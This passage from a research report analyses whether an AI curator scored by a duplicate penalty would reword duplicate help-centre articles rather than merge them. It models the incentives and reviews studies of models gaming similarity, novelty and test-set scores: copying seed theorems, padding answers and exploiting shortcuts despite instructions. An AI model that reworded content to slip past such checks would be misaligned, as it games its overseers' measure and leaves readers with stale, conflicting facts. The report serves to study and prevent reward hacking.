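The kind of documents in the store seems to matter more than their number. Krishna and colleagues varied the store for the question-answering test while keeping false alarms at 1%. These are the shares of heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers that they detected:

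| Contents of the store | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers by GPT-2 XL | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| The same, plus 43,000 AI responses collected from ChatGPT users | 97.5% | 84.8% |
| The same 3,000, plus 6,000 answers by two other models to the same questions | 95.2% | 75.4% |

Adding 43,000 responses on assorted subjects lowered the rate for embeddings by about 3 points, while adding only 6,000 answers to the same questions lowered it by 12. A help centre with 10,000 articles is far smaller than a store of 15 million, but it may have dozens of articles on neighbouring steps of one procedure. The last row is therefore probably a better guide to its problems than the results for the largest stores. BM25 lost much less accuracy in this test, which suggests that a check should compare rare words as well as embeddings.

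### Repeated rewording

A curator could also reword an article several times. Krishna and colleagues didn't test repeated paraphrasing against their defence, because they expected it to change the meaning too much. In *PADBen*, Zha and colleagues had a small language model reword 100 human texts ten times in succession. The mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the reworded texts and the originals rose from 0.085 in the early rounds to 0.122 after six and 0.134 after ten.

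The average text's similarity fell from about 0.92 to 0.88 and then 0.87. With this encoder, a check with a cutoff of 0.90 would flag the average text at first but miss it by the sixth round, while a cutoff of 0.80 would still catch it after ten. Most of the drop came early, so more rewording of the same kind would probably add little. Some of the drop may also come from lost or altered facts, which the embedding distance can't distinguish from changes of wording. Losing facts makes a text less of a duplicate, but it also makes a help-centre article worse.

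The 2026 PAN task offers indirect evidence about repeated rewording in a large collection. The language models combined two sources, then added a third and sometimes a fourth, so the earliest sources went through up to three rounds of rewriting. For papers with three sources, systems often found the last source but neither of the first two. The winning team's sentence-by-sentence search largely avoided this problem, so the early sources had left traces that methods using longer passages missed. Each round also shortened the material and mixed it with another article, so rewording only partly explains why the early sources were harder to find.

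The paraphraser could not see the score it had to lower in any of these tests. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can query a detector, including their own defence, can keep revising a text until it passes. They suggest that the company should limit the number of queries, give access only to trusted users such as teachers, and watch for series of similar requests. These precautions are designed for outsiders, but a curator under a duplicate penalty receives the result of the check as part of its own score.

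## Why rewording can pay better than merging

A curator that sees its own score may reword duplicates instead of merging them, depending largely on how much work each option takes and how often rewording gets past the check. Merging usually takes more work, because much of it involves things other than the text.

### What a good merge takes

To merge the two password articles properly, a curator has to do five things:

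1. Find every copy. The guide for new employees might contain a third version of the instructions.
2. Resolve contradictions. Neither article can show whether the link really lasts one hour or 24.
3. Keep every distinct fact, including the help-desk line that only the older article has.
4. Redirect links, so that pages pointing to a deleted article lead to the merged one.
5. Get the owners' consent. The IT team may own one article and the personnel team the other.

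The last step can take the longest. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes large organisations where no single account can cross all the ownership and access boundaries. The book is about code, but a help-centre curator could have the same problem if it is allowed to edit only one of the two articles.

A merge can also destroy information. To guard against this, Anand and colleagues apply two tests, besides limiting the merged text to 90% of the originals' length:

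- At least 60% of the judge's votes must say that nothing is lost. There are three votes, so two are enough, unless one of the entries has a strong record of helping to answer questions. In that case all three must agree.
- The merged text must keep at least 45% of the words in the originals, leaving out common words such as "the".

The word test exists because a paraphrase can keep the meaning but drop the words people search for. One merge of small-talk entries got two of the three votes, but the system rejected it because it kept only 27.9% of the words, losing "kids", "work" and "research" among others. Another merge also got two votes, but it passed because it kept 47.7%.

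The word test counts every occurrence of a word in the originals, so a perfect merge of two identical articles keeps only 50% of the words. A perfect merge of three keeps 33% and fails, so a curator who followed the rule literally would have to merge three copies two at a time.

These tests seem to make a large difference. The audit found no losses in 100 accepted merges, but it found losses in 18 of 100 merges made without the tests. With only 100 cases, the true loss rate for tested merges could be as high as about 3%. A more aggressive version, which merged without tests and also deleted entries, lost information in 385 of 615 operations.

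Anand and colleagues' system also moves links to the merged entry and archives the originals, so a person can undo a bad merge. But when entries contradict each other, its instructions require the model to keep both statements and not choose between them, so somebody would still have to find out how long the password link works.

To reword an article, the curator edits only that article, and every link still works. Unlike with merging, it doesn't have to look for a third copy, ask the other article's owner or test how long the link lasts. It should keep the article's facts, but a duplicate penalty doesn't measure whether it has.

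### When rewording scores higher

Let L be the penalty for one flagged pair (λ in the earlier formula), m the cost of merging the pair and w the cost of rewording one article, all in points of the curator's score. The costs could be deductions for each action, or points that the curator misses elsewhere because it has less time for other work. A merge always clears the flag, while a rewording clears it with probability e. Compared with doing nothing, the curator's average gain is

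merging: L − m

rewording: eL − w

Rewording pays better when eL − w is greater than L − m, which is the same as

m − w > L(1 − e).

The left side is what the curator saves by not merging, and the right side is the penalty it can still expect from rewordings that fail.

Suppose we deduct 4 points for merging and 1 for rewording. Both numbers are invented to illustrate the condition. We can set e to 0.77, the chance that the 20-band MinHash check never compares an article with a copy that has a tenth of its words replaced. With a penalty L of 10, rewording gains 6.7 and merging gains 6. With a penalty of 20, rewording gains 14.4 and merging gains 16. The two gains are equal when L is about 13.

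Setting a high enough penalty makes merging the better choice only if the curator gets a single attempt at rewording. If it can reword once more after a failure, and the attempts are independent, it clears the flag 94.7% of the time at an average cost of 1.23. With a penalty of 20, it gains 17.7, which again beats merging. The curator can do even better by rewording once and merging only if that fails.

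| Penalty | Merge | Reword once | Reword up to twice | Reword once, then merge if the flag remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 96.0 | 76.0 | 93.5 | 98.1 |

The plan in the last column beats an immediate merge at every penalty in the table, and it would at any higher one. It always clears the flag in the end, so the penalty cancels out and only the costs matter. The curator pays w for the attempt and then m with probability 1 − e, which comes to 1.92 points instead of 4. In general, trying a rewording first pays when

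e > w/m,

which here means when more than 25% of rewordings get past the check. A curator following this plan would leave 77% of the duplicates in the repository, in different words.

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption, since Metales and colleagues' results suggest that they gain little with most articles. Rewording once and then merging doesn't depend on that assumption, because it involves only one attempt.

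A larger penalty therefore helps only to the extent that the check still catches reworded copies. With a single attempt, the penalty needed to make merging the better option rises from 13 to 30 if e is 0.90, and to 300 if e is 0.99. A penalty that large would also apply to pairs that the check flags by mistake, such as the holiday calendars for two different years, so the curator would gain a lot by changing articles that were fine. If the check improved enough to bring e below 0.25, merging would beat rewording at any penalty high enough to make the curator act.

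A penalty for each pair encourages merging more in large groups of copies than in single pairs. Four copies of an article form six flagged pairs, but the curator needs only three merges or three rewordings to deal with them. If each merge or rewording takes the same effort as before and every pair clears with the same probability, the penalty at which merging does as well as rewording falls from 13 to 6.5.

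The calculation leaves out deletion, which takes less effort than merging or rewording and always clears the flag. If the effort of deleting an article were equivalent to half a point, avoiding a 10-point penalty would leave the curator with a net gain of 9.5 points. The comparison between merging and rewording matters only if something stops the curator from deleting one of the articles, such as a lack of permission or a separate deduction for lost content.

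### Why a different formula may not help

Most repositories have more duplicates than a curator can deal with at once. Suppose a merge takes four actions and a rewording takes one. A curator with 12 actions left can clear three flags by merging or about nine by rewording. Doubling the penalty for each flag doubles the gain from both methods, so the curator still does better by rewording.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, an agent such as a student divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only measurable results, such as test and homework marks, and sets a score that depends on them. Suppose the evaluator wants to encourage one action, but the agent can get results at least as good by putting less effort into other actions. The agent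 will then put no effort into the action the evaluator wants, under any score that rises with the measured results.

One unit of effort on merging clears 0.25 flags, and one unit on rewording clears 0.77. If the number of cleared flags is the only measured result, the curator can get the same result by replacing a unit of merging with about a third of a unit of rewording, so it has no reason to merge. This remains true if the organisation doubles the penalty or makes it rise steeply with the number of flags. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if any such score can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the results can too, so a more complicated formula has no advantage here.

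Suppose, in their classroom example, that an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 2 points each. An hour of preparing to cheat raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises only the homework mark, also by 3. Each shortcut is the fastest way to raise its own mark, but matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that the student does best by only studying. If studying raised each mark by just 1 point an hour, the shortcuts would match it in 40 minutes total, and no weighting would work. A duplicate penalty is like a course with only a test, and adding a second measure that merging improves and rewording doesn't could make merging worthwhile.

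The theorem assumes that the agent uses its effort as well as possible, but a language model is not a perfect optimiser. It also assumes that the evaluator knows e, which describes how effort affects the results, and few organisations do. In the model, results rise smoothly with effort, whereas a similarity check has a cutoff. A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), relaxes some of these assumptions by studying agents that try to pass a yes-or-no check, possibly without fully understanding it.

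*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version with several rounds, in which real improvements last and the effects of gaming do not, so the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Under a duplicate penalty, however, the effects of rewording do last, because a reworded article stays below the cutoff until somebody changes the check. The organisation later has to update two articles, but this counts against the curator only if the curator's score covers that later work.

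In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a score can be safe to maximise at all. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, the score that the system actually receives. They call the two hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), the true reward is higher for one and the proxy is higher for the other. In the example above, always merging is better for the organisation, but rewording first gets a higher score, so the curator's score is hackable. The conflict comes from adding the costs to the duplicate penalty, which alone would never rank rewording above merging because merging always clears the flag.

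Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the reward is incomplete but safe, because a higher score never means a less clean house. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* proves that incomplete proxies are rarely safe. If a system can follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A duplicate penalty meets neither condition because it doesn't measure whether facts are kept or whether they are correct. Safe, incomplete proxies do exist if the system can choose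 only from a finite list of policies. But Skalse's later summary, a post with the same title, says this is because a tiny change to the true reward is enough to produce one, so the result is unlikely to be of much practical use.

The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which could describe a repository of limited size. It shows that a harmful policy with a higher score exists, but not that a curator will find it, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, since almost every practical score fails it. It argues that a definition should set a minimum for the true reward and count only behaviour that falls below it as hacking. For a curator, a sensible minimum would be the value of the repository before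 the edit. Rewording the older password article would then count as hacking if it left readers worse off, for example because the two articles no longer look like versions of each other.

### Three routes to the behaviour

A curator could come to prefer rewording through training, by revising its work while watching the score, or because its operators keep the version with the best results. None of these requires an intention to deceive, a point Wahi (2026) makes about reward hacking in general in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The process only has to produce rewording sometimes and then favour it.

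In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that preceded above-average scores more likely. If a curator merges 90% of flagged pairs and rewords 10%, its average gain with a penalty of 10 is 6.07. Rewording is 0.63 above this average and merging is 0.07 below it, so training shifts the curator towards rewording. As rewording becomes more common, the average rises and merging falls further below it. This can happen without the curator representing that the check measures wording or that the repository still has two articles.

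**Revising until the score improves.** A curator can also learn within a single task, without any change to the model, by editing an article, seeing that the flag remains and editing again. With e at 0.77 and independent attempts, it needs 1.3 attempts on average. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a similar loop in which one model wrote essays and another gave scores and feedback. The scores could keep rising while human ratings of quality stayed the same or fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3.5, so it may be weaker still in current models.

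*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested the loop on 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences. A language model reviewed each paper and then edited it to address the review, for up to ten rounds. In one setting the model could make only cosmetic changes, and in another it could even invent results. The loop worked in some of the scenarios, and overall scores rose for 36% of the papers. Some of the edits may have made the papers clearer, so not every increase is necessarily a case of gaming. A curator should find a word-overlap check easier to influence than a review, because the check depends almost entirely on wording and a review depends on much more.

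**Keeping the best-scoring version.** Operators often try several versions of an agent, with different instructions or tools, and keep the one that does best. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) formalises this process as picking the candidate with the highest observed score, which is its true average plus random error. Choosing by observed score can favour rewording even when merging scores better on average. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the operator tests each version once on ten flagged pairs. A version that always merges gains 16 per pair. One that rewords each article once gains 14.4 on average, but it beats 16 whenever at least nine of its ten rewordings succeed, which happens 29% of the time. If the operator tests ten such rewording versions on separate sets of pairs, there is a 97% chance that at least one will beat the merging version. With 100 pairs in each test, that chance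 drops below 20%.

The operator may not know that the winning version rewords duplicates. Its instructions might only be to give each article its own distinctive wording, which sounds like reasonable editorial advice. Wahi reports a similar real case, in which revising an AI system's prompt to use the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred raised the judge's acceptance rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is a single case from Wahi's earlier work, but it shows that a change of wording alone can produce a large gain. Wahi notes that people can at least read a prompt, but not a model's weights. However, one bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later article.

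People who select by score seem to run into such problems regularly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly changes programs and an automatic score guides the search. A second model checked each experiment for common loopholes before it started, but reward hacks still appeared often. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users responded by running short experiments first, watching the results and rewriting the score.

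### Why a curator might merge anyway

The simplest reason is that merging can be easy. Under the condition e > w/m, rewording loses its advantage once m falls below w/e, which is 1.3 points in the example. Software can greatly reduce the effort of merging. Pan and Yu's system already merges near-duplicates automatically, and Anand and colleagues' checks take a median of 2.85 seconds. For the password articles, finding the right time limit and getting the owners' consent would take the most effort. If the organisation lets the curator request a test email and edit both articles, merging might take little more effort than rewording.

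An organisation can also instruct the curator to merge duplicates and never to reword an article just to lower its similarity. This can help, but it is not fully reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzle games with deliberate loopholes, and some still used the loopholes after being explicitly told not to. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that when models were also trained on the score, prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

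Developers already train language models to be helpful, and a model that can infer a help centre's purpose may merge duplicates by default rather than reword them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If the model rewords one flagged pair in 1,000, it has less than a 10% chance of rewording any in 100 training cases. Over 10,000 cases it almost certainly will, so good initial behaviour gives more protection in a short training run than in a long one.

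There is also evidence that selection doesn't always make reward hacking more common. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested coding agents that generated several candidate actions at each step, and a selector model chose one. A judge found only 17 cases of reward hacking among 2,300 successful attempts, and selection did not significantly increase the rate, but in one of those cases the selector repeatedly chose actions that downloaded and read the reference solution.

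In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate of hacking even fell over successive generations of agents selected by score. On 38 programming problems of a kind not used to select the agents, the first agent hacked 55%, a later one 39%, and the last still hacked 32%. The researchers can't say which changes to the agents caused the decline.

Both results come from programming, where an agent usually has to take extra steps to cheat, such as searching for a hidden solution. Rewording an article is an ordinary part of a curator's job, so a curator may do it often from the start. Neither the curator nor a person reading its edits would have an obvious reason to object.

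## What trained models have done under novelty and overlap scores

A literature search found no published experiment in which a curator penalised for duplicates learned to reword documents. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, in which models worked towards high scores for novelty, difference or accuracy. None of these models maintained a repository, so their behaviour is evidence about curators only by analogy.

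### A theorem writer that copied

The closest case is in *CompassPlay* (2026), which studies self-play, a training method in which one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) tries to solve them. In the closest experiment, the problems were theorems in Lean, a formal language whose proofs software can check. The proposer received a seed theorem, which the solver had already proved, and had to write a new one.

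The researchers wanted theorems that would be useful for training the solver. For each theorem they computed a gradient, a list of numbers showing which small changes to the solver would make it more likely to produce the proof. The proposer's reward was the cosine similarity between the new theorem's gradient and the seed's. A high value means practising on the new theorem should also help with the seed. The proposer could earn this reward only for theorems the solver proved in some but not all of its eight attempts.

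The proposer learned an easy way to match the seed's gradient, which was to submit the seed again. At iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems had a token-level Jaccard similarity above 0.8 to their seeds. When the researchers rewarded only difficulty, that share fell below 1% by iteration 40.

They then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g_new, g_seed) × (1 − J(new, seed))

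Here g is a gradient and J is the Jaccard similarity of the two statements. The reward is zero for an exact copy and a fifth of the cosine for a theorem with J = 0.8. With this reward, the share of theorems with J above 0.8 stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

A lower Jaccard similarity could just mean that the proposer had disguised its copies, so the researchers also looked for renamed ones. They took the theorems from one iteration of each run and standardised the theorem names, variable names and spacing, so that a theorem that had only been renamed would become identical to its seed. They counted a theorem as a near-copy if its Jaccard similarity to the seed was then at least 0.9.

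| Reward | Pure renamings | Near-copies after standardising | J above 0.8 before standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient match | 77.5% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Gradient match × novelty | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Difficulty | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

### Why few disguised copies appeared

Raw overlap and the number of near-copies found after standardising fell together, which counts against the simple prediction that an overlap penalty turns open copies into disguised ones. If the proposer had responded to the novelty factor by renaming more thoroughly, raw overlap would have fallen while near-copies stayed common after standardising. The proposer was already renaming heavily before the overlap penalty was introduced, so training had plenty of renamed copies to reinforce.

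There is slight evidence that training with the novelty factor led the model to disguise copies. With that factor, at least 3.0% of the theorems were near-copies that the raw overlap measure missed, compared with at least 1.9% under the difficulty reward, which had no overlap term. The researchers ran each method only once, so this difference of about one percentage point may be due to chance.

The audit also covered only iteration 39 or 40 of each run, and it could detect only renaming. A proposer can restate a theorem more deeply, for example by writing "2 divides n" instead of "n is even". The restated theorem shares fewer tokens with the seed but has much the same proof, and so probably a similar gradient. The combined reward would therefore be high for a disguise that the audit could not detect. Formal statements offer less room for such restatement than English does, because a Lean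 theorem has to use the names of existing definitions.

Writing a different theorem takes the proposer about as much effort as renaming the old one, so under the effort condition in the previous section, it also had little to gain by disguising a copy. A curator saves more effort by rewording a document, because the honest alternative is to merge it with the one it duplicates.

The proposer also had to match the seed's gradient, not just produce something different. A version that rewarded only novelty, which is closer to a bare duplicate penalty, had no copies above the 0.8 cutoff at iteration 115. However, the solver proved 7.9 fewer target theorems on average than under the difficulty reward, while with the combined reward it proved 13.6 more. These differences are small in a set of 3,323 targets, of which the solver proved about 2,000 by the end of the longer runs. They suggest that rewarding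 difference can remove visible copying without producing more useful theorems. The renaming audit did not include the novelty-only version, so the number of disguised copies among its theorems is unknown.

### Adding text instead of rewording it

A model can also lower its similarity score by keeping the repeated content and adding something else. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reports this in a small model trained on school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem and received rewards for correct final answers and for how much the answers differed.

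They measured difference with embeddings. They put the similarities between all the answers in a matrix L, added the identity matrix I, and used log det(L + I) as the diversity score. The determinant is larger when the vectors point in more different directions. For two answers with cosine similarity c,

det(L + I) = 4 − c²,

which is 3 for identical answers and 4 for answers at right angles.

The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins and then began a multiple-choice question about the sum of the powers of 5. The extra text did not affect the correctness reward, which depended only on the final answer to the original problem.

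Padding can halve the similarity score of two identical answers. Suppose each answer is followed by an equally long passage, and the two added passages are unrelated to the answer and to each other. If the encoder averages the two halves of each document, and unrelated passages have vectors at right angles, the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.5. A curator could lower the score this way by adding a section on printer settings to one password article and a section on parking permits to the other.

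Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity reward by the cosine similarity between the question and the response, so that irrelevant text would get a lower reward. The model then added text that looked relevant. After correctly calculating how many hours Bobby spent on lunch and breaks, it invented and solved a second problem about walking Bobby's dog. The embeddings behind this similarity score can detect a shared topic well but can't show whether a passage belongs in the answer.

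Chen and colleagues report that padding disappeared when they replaced the correctness reward with a separate model that scored the whole response. They give examples but no rates for any of these conditions, so the study shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often. It is still more direct evidence than the surface-rewriting test by Zhou and colleagues, who instructed a model to reword solutions, because the behaviour in Chen and colleagues' study emerged from the reward.

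### A search tool penalised for copying

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *SAGE*, where they trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The original queries already worked well, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score, so models trained this way tended to return the query unchanged.

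The researchers replaced an instruction to leave good queries alone with one that encouraged rewriting, and they deducted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document.

| Training setup | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to leave good queries alone | 50.9% | 0.671 |
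| Instruction to try rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Instruction to try rewriting, plus penalty | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new instruction accounts for 44 of the 49 percentage points by which the share of changed queries rose, although Wang and colleagues emphasise the penalty. This large effect from changing an instruction is mildly encouraging for organisations that want to tell a curator to merge. However, better rewrites also increased the reward the model was learning from, so the instruction and the reward encouraged the same behaviour.

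The penalty applied only to exact copies, so adding a question mark would have been enough to avoid it. The researchers did not measure how far the rewrites differed from the originals. Many must have been more than cosmetic, because the original queries scored 0.663 and the rewritten ones averaged 0.692. But the penalty affected only the last few per cent of queries, and the changes to these could have ranged from trivial edits to real rewrites.

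The slight fall in the search score doesn't settle this either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty forced changes to some queries that could not be improved. They also say that search engines trained on these test sets can perform worse after small, harmless changes of wording, so trivial edits could have produced the same fall. Either way, the penalty treated every unchanged query as a failure, including those the model was right to leave alone. A duplicate penalty would create the same pressure to reword the two holiday calendars.

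### Guarding a reward for difference

Later work tries to make difference count only when the text is also good. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give varied answers to open-ended requests such as "Name a shade of blue". The model answers each request six times, under instructions such as "You are role 3". Leaving out the weights, the reward for each answer is

reward = quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties.

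A separate model scores the quality, and the gate is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold for each request using the scores of five answers from the model before training. An answer that is merely strange therefore gets no reward for being different. The penalties cover excessive length, switching to another language and faulty formatting, all of which can change an embedding without adding a new idea.

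Using the distance to the nearest answer also avoids a flaw in average distance, which can be high even when every answer has an exact copy. Suppose a model gives two different answers twice each, and the distance between the two is 1. The average distance over all six pairings of the four answers is 0.67, but the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbor is 0. Chen and colleagues saw the effect of averaging when they trained models to recommend a city. With a reward for average distance, two cities accounted for 85 of 100 recommendations. With a reward based on the determinant, the model named eleven cities, although the most common still made up 45 of the 100.

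The guarded reward did produce different content. In 100 answers to the request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 distinct shades, compared with about 18 before training. Asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times in slightly different words, while the trained model named six different books. These are selected examples, but they show a model trained with an embedding-based reward moving away from rewording the same answer.

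The broader measurements are less clear. On a held-out set of open-ended requests, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482, while a second measure, which the researchers trained to predict whether two answers entail each other, rose only from 0.400 to 0.472. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the smaller rise in the second measure leaves open the possibility that some of the extra distance came from wording rather than meaning. The second measure also uses embeddings, so it can't fully separate wording from meaning.

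Removing the guards made the results worse. A model rewarded only for diversity achieved the highest diversity, but its accuracy on standard tests collapsed when it answered under the different roles. Adding quality and diversity together also worked poorly, because a small weight on diversity gave only a modest gain, while larger weights raised diversity but lowered accuracy. Removing the penalty for switching languages sometimes led the model to mix languages and lowered the quality of its answers.

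*Forty Shades of Blue* describes two earlier methods that also tie diversity to quality. DARLING multiplies a diversity score by a quality score, much as *CompassPlay* multiplies gradient match by novelty. DivPO trains the model to prefer rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones.

A quality scorer can introduce its own weakness. The scorer in *Forty Shades of Blue* tended to rate long answers higher, and the model GLM-4-9B learned to add needless introductions such as "As a model...". Removing these introductions raised its quality score on one benchmark from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it scored before training. Similarly, if a curator's quality judge favored long articles, it would reward padding even if the duplicate check did not.

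### How often agents take a shortcut

These training studies used fairly small models. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven larger AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, would use shortcuts to raise a score. Newer models have since appeared. The agents had to write programs that predicted values in tables of artificial data, and they could repeatedly revise a program and check its score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that improved this score but didn't work on a hidden test set.

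One task used near-duplicate rows of numbers rather than documents. Each row in the public test set had close copies in the training data with the same target value. Part of that value was random, so a program could not predict it exactly by learning how it depended on the other columns. A program could still get an almost perfect public score by copying the value from the nearest training row, but the hidden test set had no such copies.

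Language-model judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was 72.5% on the near-duplicate task, 82.5% on a task with repeated identities, and 16.3% on a task with random labels. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the instructions lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. The effect varied by agent, with GPT-5.4's rate falling by 24.4 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rising by 8.3.

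The judges used a broad definition of hacking, which included programs that came to rely on the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, without any deliberate exploit. The main instructions also gave agents the "simple" goal of getting the lowest error. An agent that tries many standard methods and keeps the best may therefore count as a hacker without planning to cheat. So the headline rate is a poor measure of dishonesty, but a fairly good guide to what happens when an agent can improve its score with an ordinary, permitted technique such as rewording an article.

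In runs that both judges classified as hacking, six of the seven agents each named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own records at least 88% of the time. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. An organisation that reads a curator's stated reasons might therefore find the curator openly describing rewording as a way to resolve duplicates.

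The rate also depends heavily on the task. In preliminary trials, Prasad and colleagues had several agents improve the training of a small language model and saw no clear cheating, even when they pressured the agents to get impressive results. The 57.1% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a curator would reword duplicates.

### What the cases have in common, and what nobody has tested

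The cases differ in how much of the model's output the other parts of the reward covered and how carefully the researchers checked for disguised repetition.

| Case | Score for difference or accuracy | What else earned reward | Check for disguised repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompassPlay* | Token overlap with the seed | Matching the seed's gradient | Renaming only, at one iteration |
| Chen and colleagues | Spread of embeddings | Correct final answer | Printed examples, no rates |
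| Wang and colleagues | Exact match with the input | Better search results | None |
| *Forty Shades of Blue* | Distance to the nearest embedding | Quality of the whole answer | Indirect measure of entailment |
| Prasad and colleagues | Error on a public test set | Nothing | Not applicable, though a hidden test set exposed shortcuts |

Superficial difference was most obvious where the other reward covered only part of the output, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. When a duplicate penalty is used alone, no other reward covers any of the article, so this pattern suggests a higher risk for a curator than the *CompassPlay* result does. But the cases also differ in model, task and training method, so the other reward's coverage is only a plausible explanation.

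Nobody has tested several of the conditions a curator works under. The *CompassPlay* proposer wrote formal mathematics, where synonyms are scarce, while a curator edits ordinary prose. None of the models could choose between rewording and merging. The models in the training studies produced new outputs each time, whereas a curator's edits remain in the repository and keep affecting its score.

A direct experiment would need a repository with known duplicates and a curator that can merge, reword and delete. Researchers could train one copy of the curator with a duplicate penalty and one without, then count how many claims still appear twice in the repository each copy edited. They would need the copy without the penalty for comparison, because curators also reword articles for good reasons, such as clarity. They would also need to check for lost claims, because a curator can reduce duplicates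 by deleting every version of a claim.

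## Scoring a curator so that merging pays

If a curator's score depends on how similar documents look, it can gain by rewording duplicates instead of merging them. An organisation could score things that rewording doesn't change, such as whether readers find the right answers, what each document adds to the rest, and which documents contain each fact. It could also plant reworded copies and see whether the curator merges them. These methods all take more work than a similarity check, and a curator could find a way around each one.

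### Testing a separate reader

Pan and Yu judge their store by how well another AI agent can use it. Their test world has 500 invented people, described in 5,864 one-sentence documents. The curator first tries to answer a training question in at most 15 actions. The software then reveals the correct answer, and the curator has 30 actions to improve the store. After 100 questions, each used twice, the researchers freeze the store and give it to the other agent, which can search and read it but not edit it. This agent has 15 actions per question and never sees the answers.

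The people are invented because a model may already know the answers to questions about real people. GPT-5 mini, which plays both roles, answered questions in the style of HotpotQA almost perfectly with no documents. A help centre has the same problem, since any model can guess that staff should click "Forgot password". The test questions should therefore cover the one-hour limit or the help-desk line.

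Pan and Yu tried to keep the reader's accuracy within 0.03 of its starting level while reducing how many actions it needs. They tested four groups of 34 questions, which differ in how many of their subjects (people, places, jobs and so on) appeared in training.

| Questions | F1 before curation | F1 after | Actions, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.618 | 0.912 | 0.75 |
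| New, both subjects covered | 0.765 | 0.941 | 0.88 |
| New, one subject covered | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.98 |
| New, no subject covered | 0.794 | 0.765 | 1.02 |

The benefit disappears for subjects the training questions didn't cover. On a second benchmark, F1 for questions on such subjects fell from 0.765 to 0.718, because pages about other subjects took up places in the search results. An organisation that tests only popular questions could therefore miss damage to the rest of its repository.

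The gains in the table came almost entirely from new links and index pages, so they are not evidence about merging. The preliminary run in the first section, in which the store grew fivefold and the reader did worse, is more relevant. A person reviewing that run's edits one at a time would probably have approved them, because each looked constructive. A duplicate penalty might not have stopped them either if the new documents were worded differently enough.

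A reader test can still miss reworded duplicates, because a reader who finds either of two correct copies gets the answer right. The duplicates cause harm later, when somebody updates only one. The organisation could test for this by changing a fact, telling the curator once, and then questioning the reader. If the curator corrects one of two copies and the reader is equally likely to find either, about half the answers will be wrong.

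The test is also too noisy to score a single merge reliably. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system at IBM that collects short lessons from an agent's past work. When they repeated runs with identical settings, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the total number of successes barely changed. They treat a difference of fewer than about five tasks as noise. Merging the password articles would affect only a few questions, so the organisation would have to score many edits together.

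Pan and Yu report 8,200 to 13,700 tokens per question, so a test of 100 questions takes about a million tokens. That is practical every week but not after every edit.

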